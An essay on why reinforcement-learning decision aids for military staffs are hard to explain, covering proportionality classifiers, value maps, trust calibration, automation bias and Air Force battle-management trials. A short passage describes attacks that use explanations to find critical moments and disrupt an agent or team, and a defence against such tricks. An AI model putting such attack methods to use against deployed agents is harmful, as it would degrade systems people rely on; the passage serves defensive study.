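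The software receives four facts about a planned attack: how severe the injuries to civilians would be, how severe the deaths, whether it would damage civilian objects, and how large the military advantage is. These make 54 possible situations. The software labels each one "proportional" or "disproportional", gaining 10 points if the label matches rules that experts wrote and losing 10 if it doesn't. In a second version, the injuries include psychological harm.

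Maathuis compared two learning methods, SARSA and PPO. SARSA is a close relative of Q-learning that updates each estimate using the action the program takes next. PPO adjusts the probability of each answer directly and limits how much any one update can change it. PPO's answers matched the rules in every situation, in both versions. SARSA's matched in 44% of cases without psychological harm and 41% with it, which is worse than flipping a coin. In the first version, SARSA approved more than half of the disproportional attacks, which the rules forbid.

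The rewards barely showed this. SARSA's levelled off at about 48 points per training episode and PPO's at about 52, so the two would have seemed nearly equal to anyone who compared only rewards. The 48 is also puzzling, because a program that is right 44% of the time and gains or loses 10 points per answer should lose 1.2 points per answer on average. Whatever the cause, this is a good reason to look at a policy's individual answers as well as its total reward.

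PPO's perfect score is also limited evidence of its usefulness, because the experts' rules already gave the right answer for all 54 situations and the program learned to repeat them. A printed list of those answers would work as well and be easier to check. Learning would be useful if the software had to handle situations the rules did not cover, but a perfect score on the original 54 is no evidence that it could. Maathuis acknowledges that overfitting, in which a model learns its examples without learning anything general, is a possible problem.

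The paper calls such models transparent because a table connects each situation to an answer. An engineer or a lawyer could read through the table, but a commander would receive only the word "disproportional". The software doesn't show which of the four facts determined the answer, or how much smaller the expected harm would have to be for the answer to change. It also takes the four facts as given, although deciding whether expected deaths are "medium" or "high" is probably the hardest part of the judgement. Maathuis reports no test with commanders or legal advisers.

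### Showing the values to a planner

Vasankari and Virtanen argue that a complex agent's suggestions are hard to use in planning because its decisions are not transparent, a problem the other designers mostly do not address. They therefore propose showing planners a map of the estimated values instead of a recommended action.

The program trains agents with an actor-critic method in several scenarios, which might include a landing, an air raid and a battle between ships. It keeps the critics, the parts that estimate value, and combines them into one. A planner can give more weight to the scenarios that seem most important. The program then places units at random many times, uses the combined critic to estimate the value of each arrangement, and assigns that value to the squares where the units stood. Squares that receive high values appear bright on the map.

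Vasankari and Virtanen tried this on a grid of 100 by 100 squares resembling the Baltic Sea. After 5,000 random arrangements, at least three areas stood out. For a second map, the program moved three units within a set distance of their starting positions and tried 100,000 arrangements. The favoured positions were in the north, towards the west or further east. They intend the maps for planners, though no planner took part in producing them. A commander who wanted to put a unit somewhere else could look up that position's value instead of having to accept or reject a whole plan.

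This gives a planner much more to work with than a single recommendation does. It also differs from the explanations that the dispatching officer wanted, because the map is itself the advice and doesn't describe how an actor chose anything. Nor does the map show why an area is bright. The critic may rate it highly because it lies outside enemy radar range or because enemy ships in the simulator rarely went there. The first reason might hold in a real battle, while the second might be an accident of training.

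The way the program makes the map also affects what a planner sees. The values on the first map are sums, so when there are few samples, a square can look better just because the program happened to try it more often. The program then gives each block of 16 squares the value of its best square, which makes the map easier to read but can make a whole block look good because of one position. One method that Vasankari and Virtanen suggest for combining the critics is to average their weights. Averaging the weights of neural networks does not generally average the values they produce, so the combined critic could give a position a high value even though none of the original critics did.

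## Why these policies are hard to explain and why few builders try

Much of the difficulty in explaining these policies comes from what a value is and how a program learns it. That difficulty would remain even if every developer gave up neural networks, which people often blame for the lack of explanations because nobody can read their weights. The invented policy that sent H2 had only three weights, and the officer still learned very little from its total of 28.5. The rest of the difficulty comes from how researchers choose, test and publish their work.

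### One number for many futures and several aims

A value is an average, so very different forecasts can produce the same value. In the dispatching example, keeping a helicopter by the busy sector is worth 7 points. That 7 could come from a 70% chance of an ordinary call worth 10 points, or from a 1% chance of a mass-casualty attack worth 700. The officer should check whether the sector is still busy in the first case, and ask the intelligence staff how likely an attack is in the second. But the trained weight is 7 in both cases, so the officer can't tell from it which to do.

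Lookahead policies have an advantage here, because they could show the officer some of the futures they simulate. The officer could then see where the proposed plan leads and why the rejected plans turned out worse. Researchers discussed this kind of explanation at a 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, as Baier, Keane and colleagues report in *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*. But lookahead policies usually generate their futures at random, so the same inputs can produce different recommendations. An officer who asked twice might get H2 and then H1, and would need to know that the two options are nearly tied.

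Adding up rewards also combines aims that a commander would consider separately. In *Approximate Dynamic Programming for the Military Inventory Routing Problem* (2020), the study behind the cargo-drone policy, each flight involves a tradeoff between today's deliveries and later ones. Suppose one route delivers supplies worth 20 points today but reduces later deliveries by 8 points, because the enemy will probably shoot down some drones. A safer route delivers 13 points today and reduces later deliveries by 1. Both routes total 12, so the aid ranks them equally. But a commander whose troops are out of water today would prefer the first route, and one who expects heavy fighting next week would prefer the second.

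Participants at the seminar disagreed about what a goal is. Some thought a reward function could contain the user's goal, while others said goals usually describe situations to reach. An order such as "hold the bridge until dawn" describes a situation. To turn it into a reward function, a designer has to decide how much reward to give for holding the bridge until an hour before dawn, and the commander may never hear about that decision.

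Neural networks are also hard to explain in the terms officers use. One unit in the middle layer of a dispatching network might respond strongly when H1 is busy, two priority calls are waiting and a third helicopter is about to land. That combination may help to predict future reward, but staff officers have no word for it. They think in terms such as "reserve" and "coverage", and training does not make the network's units correspond to these.

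Units in image classifiers are easier to interpret. In a talk at the seminar, Wojciech Samek said that individual units often encode concepts that people can understand, particularly in image classifiers. An analyst can look at the pictures that activate a unit and notice that they all contain wheels. To do the same for Jenkins's dispatching network, the analyst would have to work out what many lists of 50 numbers have in common.

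### The enemy's reply, other units and the simulator

The reason for an action may also lie many steps ahead. Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Level Explainability*, point out that a decisive action can look disadvantageous until its benefits appear much later. Suppose an aid tells a battalion commander to abandon a hill. At first the battalion only loses ground. The withdrawal works if the enemy follows and comes within range of the battalion's artillery. If the enemy stops on the hilltop, the battalion has given up good ground and gained nothing.

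A full explanation would therefore have to cover the enemy's possible replies, the battalion's answers to them, and so on. If each side has three options at every step, five exchanges give 59,049 possible sequences. Somebody has to pick the few that the commander will see, and the most likely sequence may not be the one that would change the commander's mind. The estimates of which sequences are likely also come from how the simulated enemy behaved in training. If that enemy always pursued, the value of withdrawing was calculated on the basis that the enemy would pursue, and the commander can't see this from the value alone.

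When several units act together, it is also unclear how much credit each deserves for the result. Suppose a radar and a launcher earn 10 points by stopping a missile together. If either had been missing, the team would have earned nothing, so each seems to be worth 10 points. Their contributions then add up to 20 for a 10-point result.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, solve this arithmetically. An analyst adds the members to the team in every possible order, records how much each one contributes on joining, and takes the average. Here, whichever member joins first contributes nothing and the other contributes 10, so each gets 5. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe using the same idea to credit individual training examples, and note that the original version takes a lot of computation. A team of just 20 field units has more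 than a million possible subgroups. Even when an analyst can compute the split, it may not help. A commander considering moving the radar needs to know that the launcher is useless without it, but "5 points each" suggests that half the defence would remain.

Shared tasks also mean that one unit may cause another's odd behaviour. Cheng and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker distorted the observations of one member of a cooperating team, and the whole team's performance fell significantly. In an air defence network, a faulty sensor at one battery could cause a strange recommendation to another.

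The simulator can be as opaque as the policy. According to the seminar report by Baier and colleagues, a user who can run a simulator but not see inside it can still vary the plan or the assumptions and watch how the expected reward changes. Access to the simulator's internal state allows much more, such as estimates of when key events will happen or video clips of revealing moments. An air defence officer might learn from these that most missiles get through while the launchers are reloading. But a staff that buys a finished policy may get no access to the simulator, and then it can't find out which assumptions about reloading, weather or the enemy underlie the policy's values.

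*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026), a later overview of the field, therefore treats the environment as something that may itself need explaining. This includes how the designers defined the states, rewards and discount factor, and where their model differs from the real world.

### Why feature attribution leaves out time

Many of the standard explanation tools come from research on single predictions, a different kind of problem from reinforcement learning. The 2026 overview traces this focus partly to a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which did much to shape the priorities of explainable AI. Much of the early work concentrated on systems that make a single decision, such as neural-network classifiers. The wish for explanations predates these tools, since designers of rule-based expert systems had long considered the ability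 to justify a decision essential.

One of these tools is feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it influenced the output. A common version changes or hides an input and measures how the output changes. For a photograph, the scores might appear as a bright patch over a tank's turret, and an analyst can see at once that the software relied on the right part of the image.

The method also works on the dispatching policy, to a limited extent. Suppose an analyst changes only H1's sector in the input, from busy to quiet. The total for sending H2 falls from 28.5 to 24, while the total for sending H1 stays at 26, so the policy now recommends H1. The method therefore correctly marks H1's sector as decisive. The method could also expose a bad policy, because if the decisive input had been H1's tail number, the officer would know that something was wrong.

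But an officer told only "H1's sector" still doesn't know that the sector matters because of expected calls, how soon they might come, or what the aid would do with H1 when one came. Baier and colleagues object that feature attribution in general may reveal which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. Cheng and colleagues similarly find that these methods often explain low-level features rather than high-level decisions.

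Other methods identify important moments instead of important features. In StateMask, which Cheng and colleagues describe, a second network learns to replace the policy's actions with random ones wherever this barely affects the final reward. The critical moments are those where it leaves the actions unchanged. After an air defence exercise, such a method might show that the outcome depended on a decision in the twelfth minute.

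This explanation takes time into account, but the user still has to study the highlighted moments and work out what they reveal about the strategy. It also suits a review after the exercise better than a decision during one. A commander would most want help in unfamiliar situations, but some related methods learn from recorded runs, and Cheng and colleagues warn that these methods are limited in judging situations missing from the recordings.

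Researchers in automated planning have had a better tool for explaining decisions for decades. Their programs often work from a written list of what each action requires and what it changes, so they can record which later step an action makes possible. That record can be used to explain, for example, that a helicopter should refuel now because a long flight comes next. A value function contains only the estimated total, with no record of these links.

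Baier and colleagues argue that every explanation method they review could, in principle, be used outside the sub-area that produced it, but that researchers seldom look across the whole field. One of their examples is model reconciliation, in which the system finds a difference between its picture of the task and the user's, and explains that difference. For example, the officer may believe that H1 can lift casualties by hoist, while the aid's data show that the hoist is broken. Telling the officer this would settle the disagreement without any explanation of future values. Very little work has applied the method to reinforcement learning.

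### Strategies that experts would not have tried

Andrulis and colleagues, several of whom worked at the German company Aleph Alpha, argue that the hardest recommendations to explain are those that go beyond human practice. In reinforcement learning, the designer specifies the problem but not the solution, so the program can find strategies that no expert would suggest. Their best-known example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which AlphaGo won. The seminar report adds that the move was at first considered a mistake, even though Go has fixed rules and a finite board.

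They argue that people come to trust a system by testing it or by understanding it. Realistic tests of a strategy are often impossible, so trust depends more on understanding. But most explanation methods assume that an expert who sees the reasons for an action can easily judge whether it is right. An expert's intuition is unreliable when the system's strategy is better than their own.

Andrulis and colleagues conclude that explanations should use the concepts of the user's field instead of a network's inputs and outputs. They borrow from scenario planning, a method businesses use to plan for possible futures. The user should see what is likely to happen, what would happen if circumstances changed, what risks come from chance or other people's behaviour, and how well the model fits the present situation. In the hill example, the commander would learn that the enemy will probably follow, that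 the battalion loses the hill if the enemy doesn't, and that the simulated enemies in training rarely had this much artillery.

The argument is plausible, but the paper is a position paper that draws mainly on games and tests no explanations. One of its examples suggests that people can learn from a strange strategy without an explanation. After losing to the program OpenAI Five, a leading player of the video game Dota 2 said that players now mostly copy the program's style. They learned it by watching the program win. Unlike a battalion commander, though, players can watch many matches and lose a few without serious harm while they learn.

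The argument also matters less for many of the aids that researchers have built so far, because a short explanation in familiar terms would probably be enough. Any dispatcher understands the idea of keeping a helicopter near a busy sector, even if the usual rule doesn't account for it. The withdrawal from the hill is a harder case, because the recommendation might reflect a real insight or exploit a flaw in the simulator, and the commander has no obvious way to tell which.

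### Neural networks are only part of the cause

Neural networks are only part of the reason these policies lack explanations. Jenkins's weighted sum and the cargo-drone policy, which uses the same kind of formula, don't use neural networks, but both came with performance figures and no reasons for individual recommendations. Developers could print each feature's contribution to a weighted sum beside the total with almost no extra work.

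A weighted sum can also be complicated. A third-order polynomial of 50 features that includes only the powers of each feature has 150 weights plus a constant, about as many as Jenkins's smallest neural network. If it also includes every product of features, it has more than 23,000. A polynomial is still easier to analyze than a network because its output is the sum of its terms, but an officer could not read either during a call.

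Most of the other difficulties apply whether the policy is a neural network or a weighted sum. A weighted sum also averages over possible futures, merges the commander's aims into one reward and depends on a simulated enemy. A neural network adds two real obstacles, because its internal features have no names and nobody can divide its output neatly among its inputs. Replacing the network would remove only those two obstacles.

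Developers often defend neural networks by arguing that readable policies perform worse. Andrulis and colleagues, for example, write that policies that are interpretable by design perform poorly, and that a simplified copy of a superhuman strategy would probably lose what made the original superhuman.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes that such a trade-off is necessary. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that readable models often predict about as well as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. A readable model also helps analysts notice mistakes in their data, and correcting these can make the model more accurate. An explanation added to an unreadable model cannot match that model everywhere,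 because an explanation that did would be the same model. She therefore recommends building a readable model from the start when the stakes are high.

The military results partly support each side. In the small evacuation problems, the policies that grouped similar situations came so close to the best possible result that no neural network could have improved on them by much. In Jenkins's larger problem, the network beat the weighted sum, even though the inputs were the kind of meaningful quantities Rudin has in mind. But this compares only one network with one formula. If Rudin is right, an analyst should first try to improve the formula, for example by adding a feature for whether a sector has any cover left. A fair test would compare the network with the best readable policy that analysts can build.

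Rudin's main examples are also single predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Her argument probably applies to choosing between two helicopters, but it is less certain to apply to a game like Dota 2, where OpenAI Five chose among as many as 170,000 actions on each of up to 80,000 turns.

A readable policy may take more effort to build even where it performs just as well. Anna Lukina told the Dagstuhl seminar that decision trees make attractive policies but are hard to construct. Existing methods may need an accurate policy to imitate or a formal model of the environment, and they may not guarantee that the finished tree is correct or small. She was presenting a faster method, so the work may get easier. For now, a developer who already has a working network needs a reason to take on the second, difficult job of producing a readable policy.

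### Why few builders try

Shukla, Dozier and Henslee (2024), in *Learning behavior of offline reinforcement learning agents*, call the inability of these models to explain their decisions a major barrier to adoption, especially in defence. If they are right, developers who want people to use their policies have a strong reason to explain them. Few try, and several practical obstacles may explain why, although the evidence for some is much better than for others.

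The best-documented reason is that researchers have not agreed on how to measure a good explanation. Cheng and colleagues describe one common test of faithfulness. Researchers disturb the features or moments that an explanation marks as critical, then check whether the policy performs much worse. The test is useful, but an explanation could pass it by listing 20 of Jenkins's 50 numbers, which would not help a dispatcher. Groups at the Dagstuhl seminar proposed many other measures, including understanding, trust, completeness and mental effort. These can conflict, since a more complete explanation usually takes more effort to read.

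One of the groups agreed that explanation methods are very hard to compare because so much depends on context and the field is so fragmented. It proposed an "xAI gym", a shared set of test problems, agents and questionnaires, but worried that researchers would chase scores instead of insight. The seminar's organisers still listed a unified taxonomy of explanations as a critical next step in their 2026 overview. A researcher who adds explanations to a dispatching policy therefore has no standard result to report.

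By contrast, researchers can report performance as a number. The published military studies concentrate on that number, and it is reasonable to infer that this focus discourages researchers from working on explanations. They may also leave explanations out because they write for other analysts, who care more about the solution method than about what a duty officer sees on screen.

Testing explanations on people takes time and money, which the seminar report documents as a difficulty. Researchers often run these tests on people who are easier to recruit than commanders. Cheng and colleagues mention a survey of 31 university students about videos that highlighted what a game-playing program was attending to. Claudia Goldman told the seminar about an online study of automated driving with more than 800 participants. Commanders may rarely be available for such tests. This is an inference that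 fits their absence from the work of Maathuis and of Vasankari and Virtanen, but those researchers may simply have had other priorities.

Secrecy probably matters too, but the evidence is indirect. Armed forces have reason to restrict real casualty data, war plans and weapon details. Outside researchers then have to invent scenarios, and they can't check whether an explanation would make sense to someone who knows the real ones. Most of the air combat works that Pierron and Lahire compared have no public code. That makes it harder for others to add explanations to existing policies, but researchers in many fields don't publish their code, so secrecy may not be the reason.

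Explanations can also help an enemy. In experiments that Cheng and colleagues describe, attackers used explanations to find the moments when a policy's actions mattered most. Interfering at 10% of time steps substantially reduced the policy's reward, and more faithful explanations led to more effective attacks. A military developer might therefore keep explanations secret or not build them, though there is no direct evidence that any has done so.

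The same knowledge can help the defender. In one simulated game, an opponent confused a trained agent by pretending to fall over. Researchers used explanations to find the moments when the trick worked. They then hid the opponent's movements from the agent at those moments, which raised the agent's win rate significantly. A developer who never explains a policy, even privately, may miss this kind of weakness and leave it open to an enemy.

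## What commanders need before they can rely on a recommendation

Developers who explain a policy should aim to help officers follow the aid when it is likely to be right and overrule it when it is likely to be wrong. Increasing officers' trust in the aid isn't enough, because they can trust a bad one.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Researchers who study automation distinguish between trust, reliance and trustworthiness, although "trust" can mean any of these in everyday speech. Trust is an officer's expectation that the aid will help. Reliance is the act of following its advice. Trustworthiness is how well the aid does its job, regardless of whether the officer follows its advice. An officer with three minutes and no other information may rely on an aid without trusting it. Another may trust an aid that recommends sending H2 but send H1 because the brigade commander has ordered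 H2 to stay where it is.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes three grounds on which people trust a machine. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it to do.

For the dispatching aid, evidence of performance might be last month's response times. Process is the way the aid adds estimated future value to the immediate reward. Purpose depends largely on the reward function, for example how much weight it gives to urgent casualties. An explanation of a single recommendation mostly helps the officer understand process, so it can't replace a test record or a discussion of priorities.

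A new aid has no record of real missions. Lee and See describe research in which people's trust in automation began with faith in its purpose and only later depended on its behaviour. Trust between people usually grows in roughly the reverse order. Officers may therefore start by trusting what the makers say about an aid, when they have the least experience to check it against.

An officer's trust in a decision aid is calibrated when it matches what the aid can do. Suppose an officer has to make 100 calls, 60 during heavy fighting and 40 on quiet days. The aid is right 90% of the time in heavy fighting, compared with 70% for the officer alone, but on quiet days it is right only 50% of the time, compared with the officer's 80%. An officer who follows the aid only in heavy fighting would get 86 calls right, compared with 74 by either always following it or never following it.

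| | Right in heavy fighting (of 60) | Right on quiet days (of 40) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the aid | 54 | 20 | 74 |
| Never follow the aid | 42 | 32 | 74 |
| Follow it only in heavy fighting | 54 | 32 | 86 |

Over-reliance and under-reliance each led to 12 fewer good decisions in this case. An officer who knew only that the aid was right 74% of the time couldn't avoid either mistake, because the officer was also right 74% of the time. It helps to know that the aid does well in heavy fighting and badly on quiet days, and which of the two the current situation resembles.

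Under-reliance is harder to spot than over-reliance because nobody sees what the rejected advice would have achieved. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a DARPA trial in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Without a record of how the assistant performed in similar flights, nobody can tell whether he was right to switch it off.

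### What the aid is doing, why, and what it expects

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed a model of what a machine should show its user in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency*, a report from the Army Research Laboratory. They built it on a standard account of situation awareness, in which a person notices what is happening, understands it and anticipates what comes next. Their model has a level of information to support each of these. Applied to the choice between H1 and H2, it might look like this:

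| Level | What the officer should learn | What the screen might show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the aid is trying to do and what it proposes | Send H2 to this call and keep H1 by the busy sector |
| 2 | Why it proposes this | H2 gives up 2 points on this patient and gains 4.5 on later ones |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | The chance of an urgent call from the busy sector in the next hour, and how far that estimate could be off |

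The dispatching policy contains the information for the top two rows but not the third, because it doesn't forecast individual calls. Developers could add a separate forecast, but it might be inconsistent with the assumptions behind the trained values, and the officer would then be reading a prediction that had no part in the recommendation. Chen and colleagues' model describes what a user needs to know but doesn't guarantee that the information accurately reflects how the recommendation was computed.

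Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Thirty participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through military missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first and a second plan, and the participant chose between them. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three settings. One setting showed only level 1 information, another added the agent's reasoning, and the third also included its projections and uncertainty.

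The agent's preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions, because the agent did not account for outside information such as new intelligence or the commander's intent. A participant who always accepted its preferred plan would have been right in only 15 of 24 missions. As the agent showed more information, participants chose more accurately, trusted it more and found it easier to use. Their workload did not increase, either in their own ratings or on objective measures, and they did not take longer to respond, although some earlier studies had found that transparency increased both time and effort.

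This result is encouraging, and the study was well designed because participants had to reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. But the experimenters wrote the agent's reasons and controlled its mistakes, and participants could catch those mistakes by comparing the plan with information in front of them. An officer who suspects that a simulated enemy behaved unrealistically in training has no similar information to check against.

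More information does not always help, as Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*. Sixty participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and keeping in touch with headquarters. An agent suggested changes to the route and was right about two-thirds of the time. One group saw only its suggestions, another also saw its reasons, and a third saw the reasons plus more detail about the information behind them. Participants who saw the reasons without the extra detail accepted fewer bad suggestions than those who saw no reasons. Participants who also got the extra detail, which they had to interpret for themselves, accepted more bad suggestions than those who saw the reasons alone.

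The two experiments are compatible because they added different kinds of information. Mercado and colleagues added projections that bore directly on which plan to choose, while Wright and colleagues added detail whose implications for the route were less clear. A dispatcher would probably benefit from seeing how likely another urgent call is, but might do worse if shown all 50 numbers that describe the situation. Neither experiment used a learned policy or included commanders.

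### Automation bias

People sometimes accept a machine's bad recommendation over contrary evidence or their own judgement, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) looked for both over-reliance on AI and reluctance to use it, in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own side or to an enemy. Some then received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The experimenters also varied how they described the adviser, including how thoroughly it had been tested.

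People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to the machine's advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overestimate their competence. People's reliance on the advice also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident they were in their own answers and how the adviser was described.

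The study suggests that a short introductory course could make officers more likely to accept bad advice. However, it compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it doesn't show that training would have the same effect on an individual. Its participants were also members of the public, who answered questions about pictures and weren't responsible for anyone's life. Officers might be more careful or more hurried than they were.

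The best-known military case comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot system classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

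The system's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might use. The battery also did not register the signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. The crew had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

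An explanation might have helped that crew if it had been short enough. "Matches a missile profile that also fits a landing aircraft" would have given them a reason to hesitate. But hesitating would have been dangerous if the object had been a missile aimed at their radar, so the crew would also have needed to know how likely such an attack was.

In its 2005 review of the Patriot's performance, the US Defense Science Board reported that Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during the month of major combat, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board noted that designers had made the system largely automatic to cope with heavy missile attacks. This was the wrong balance in a sky full of friendly aircraft, and the board recommended more operator involvement, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Patriot is a weapon system, and its operators had less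 time to decide than most planning staffs do. Still, in the Tornado case the software advised and people decided, as is supposed to happen with decision aids.

### When options arrive faster than anyone can read them

The US Air Force has been measuring how much faster battle staffs work with machine help. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) bring software developers and battle managers together for about two weeks. In DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in summer 2025, seven teams built tools to choose the best available weapon for a given target.

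The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and that two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. An officer trying to keep up with just one vendor would have less than 0.6 seconds per solution, too little time to evaluate it.

Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer involved in the trials, told The War Zone that the tools took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while human crews took about 16 minutes to produce three. That makes the tools about 120 times faster. Collins notes that Col. John Ohlund, who directs the programme, instead reported a 16-fold gain. The two officers may have been measuring different parts of the work, so a buyer should ask which parts each measured before repeating either figure.

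The time saved depends largely on how long people spend checking the plans. An officer who takes one minute over each of ten plans finishes in just over ten minutes, almost six minutes sooner than the crew working alone. At a minute and a half per plan, the saving is less than a minute. Checking only the top three would take under five minutes, but the officer would then be relying on the tool to have ranked the best plans highest. A crew that writes its own plans also learns why it rejected the alternatives, which an officer who receives finished plans has to work out or do without.

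Skipping the checks would be risky. Claude said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and gave the example of choosing an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud. In one case described by the Department of War, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. An officer given ten plans would get three invalid ones on average at 70% and one at 90%, and wouldn't know which they were.

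Tools scored better in the next trial, DASH 3. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that they generated complex courses of action in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tools' plans were viable and tactically valid. Human crews took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans passed, so a human plan can't be assumed to be the safe alternative. But the comparison is between the best tools and typical human performance. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so people introduced problems such as closed airfields by hand. Weather was the reason the earlier tool's choice of an infrared weapon was a mistake.

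Operators' trust rose during DASH 3. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who had been sceptical, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust because they gave her a good starting point. Her trust sounds calibrated, since she expected to finish the work herself. The general rise in trust is weaker evidence of calibration, because operators may also have been rejecting fewer invalid plans. The Air Force's published accounts give the speed, number and validity of the machines' plans, but not how often operators caught a bad one.

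Senior Airman Besner Carranza told Collins that in most cases the tools gave the reasoning behind their rankings. This could help an officer find a bad plan quickly, for example by showing that the tool had assumed clear skies. But reasons take time to read, and the published accounts don't establish whether the stated reasons produced the rankings.

It is also unclear which methods the tools in the DASH trials used. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the tools in the first trial as "agentic AI", and Henley mentions large language models when discussing the risk of invented outputs. Some tools may have used reinforcement learning, but the trials are evidence about tempo, which would cause the same difficulty with any algorithm.

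The Air Force has continued its experiments in 2026. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reports faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in a related experiment. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes a later trial with changing rules of engagement and problems that had no perfect answer. The later trial is a better test of advice to commanders than weapon matching, because the hard part is weighing one aim against another. Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory said it showed that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources, but the account includes no performance figures. The most important open question is probably whether operators use the freed attention to examine recommendations or to handle more of them.

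In September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### What each person on the staff needs

If a commander has only a minute or two, other people have to do most of the checking beforehand. The division of work below is an inference from each person's role, and none of the experiments above tested it on a real staff.

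At the moment of decision, the commander needs only a little information: the recommendation, the best alternative, what the recommended choice gives up, and which assumption, if false, would reverse it. In the dispatching example, this might be "send H2, which is slower for this patient, unless the busy sector has gone quiet." The commander also needs to know whether the present situation resembles the ones the aid trained on. Long before that, the commander has to decide whether to use the aid at all. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use an aid, and prepare those forces to change its settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change.

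A staff analyst has more time and should be able to examine the recommendation in detail. The analyst needs to see the inputs and how old they are, the separate parts of each total, and the results for the options the aid rejected. Being able to change an input and rerun the comparison is even more useful. If H1 is due for maintenance in two hours, the analyst can enter that H1 will soon be unavailable and see whether the aid still recommends H2. If the software has no place to enter such a fact, the analyst should tell the commander that the recommendation does not account for it.

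A legal adviser needs the facts and priorities behind a recommended action more than its value. In an attack, the adviser needs to know why the staff believes the target is military, how much harm to civilians it expects, how reliable those judgements are, and whether a different weapon or time would reduce the harm. The adviser also has to find out whether the aid's reward accounts for civilian harm. The reward in Ma's weapon-selection simulation, for example, doesn't, so a high score there doesn't show whether an attack would be lawful. An investigator may later ask what the commander knew at the time, so the unit needs a record of what the screen showed and which version of the software produced it.

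Testers have to judge recommendations that the aid has not made yet. To do this, they need access to the simulator, the reward function and the training conditions, and enough trial runs to find the situations in which the aid fails. They also need to test the aid together with the officers who will use it. A less accurate aid with obvious mistakes could be safer than one that is right 90% of the time but makes mistakes so plausible that officers never catch them. CSET proposes that units using such aids go through regular certification and share performance data with analysts and testers. It also suggests examinations for operators involved in lethal operations, and a "responsible AI officer" in each unit who would record incidents much as safety officers record mishaps.

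A commander can safely act on a two-line explanation if the analyst has checked the inputs that day and the tester has established where the aid fails. Without that work, the explanation only makes the output "H2" more persuasive.

### What the rules require

The best-known American rule, Directive 3000.09, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. The Pentagon's 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand and give them transparent feedback on the system's status. These interface requirements are more about showing what the system is doing than explaining why.

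A program that dispatches medical helicopters or compares courses of action falls outside the directive. The boundary is less clear for software built into a weapon. The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons to include systems that point out potential targets to an operator or rank selected targets by priority. A ranking tool could therefore fall under the directive when it is part of a missile battery but outside it when it runs on a planner's laptop, even if it gives the same advice in both places.

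The directive may also have changed, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon in June to update it within 90 days and review it every year. Public reports do not establish whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. The same memorandum holds commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties and privacy when they use AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that fielded systems should be robust, steerable and controllable and should preserve clear lines of accountability, but an aid could have all these qualities and still give no reasons for its recommendations.

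Rules for decision aids that aren't weapons may come from another part of the memorandum. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reports that the memorandum rescinded the previous national security memorandum on AI and its guidance, and ordered new governance policies for AI in national security systems within 90 days. Those policies could cover all command software, but how much explanation they require will depend on their text.

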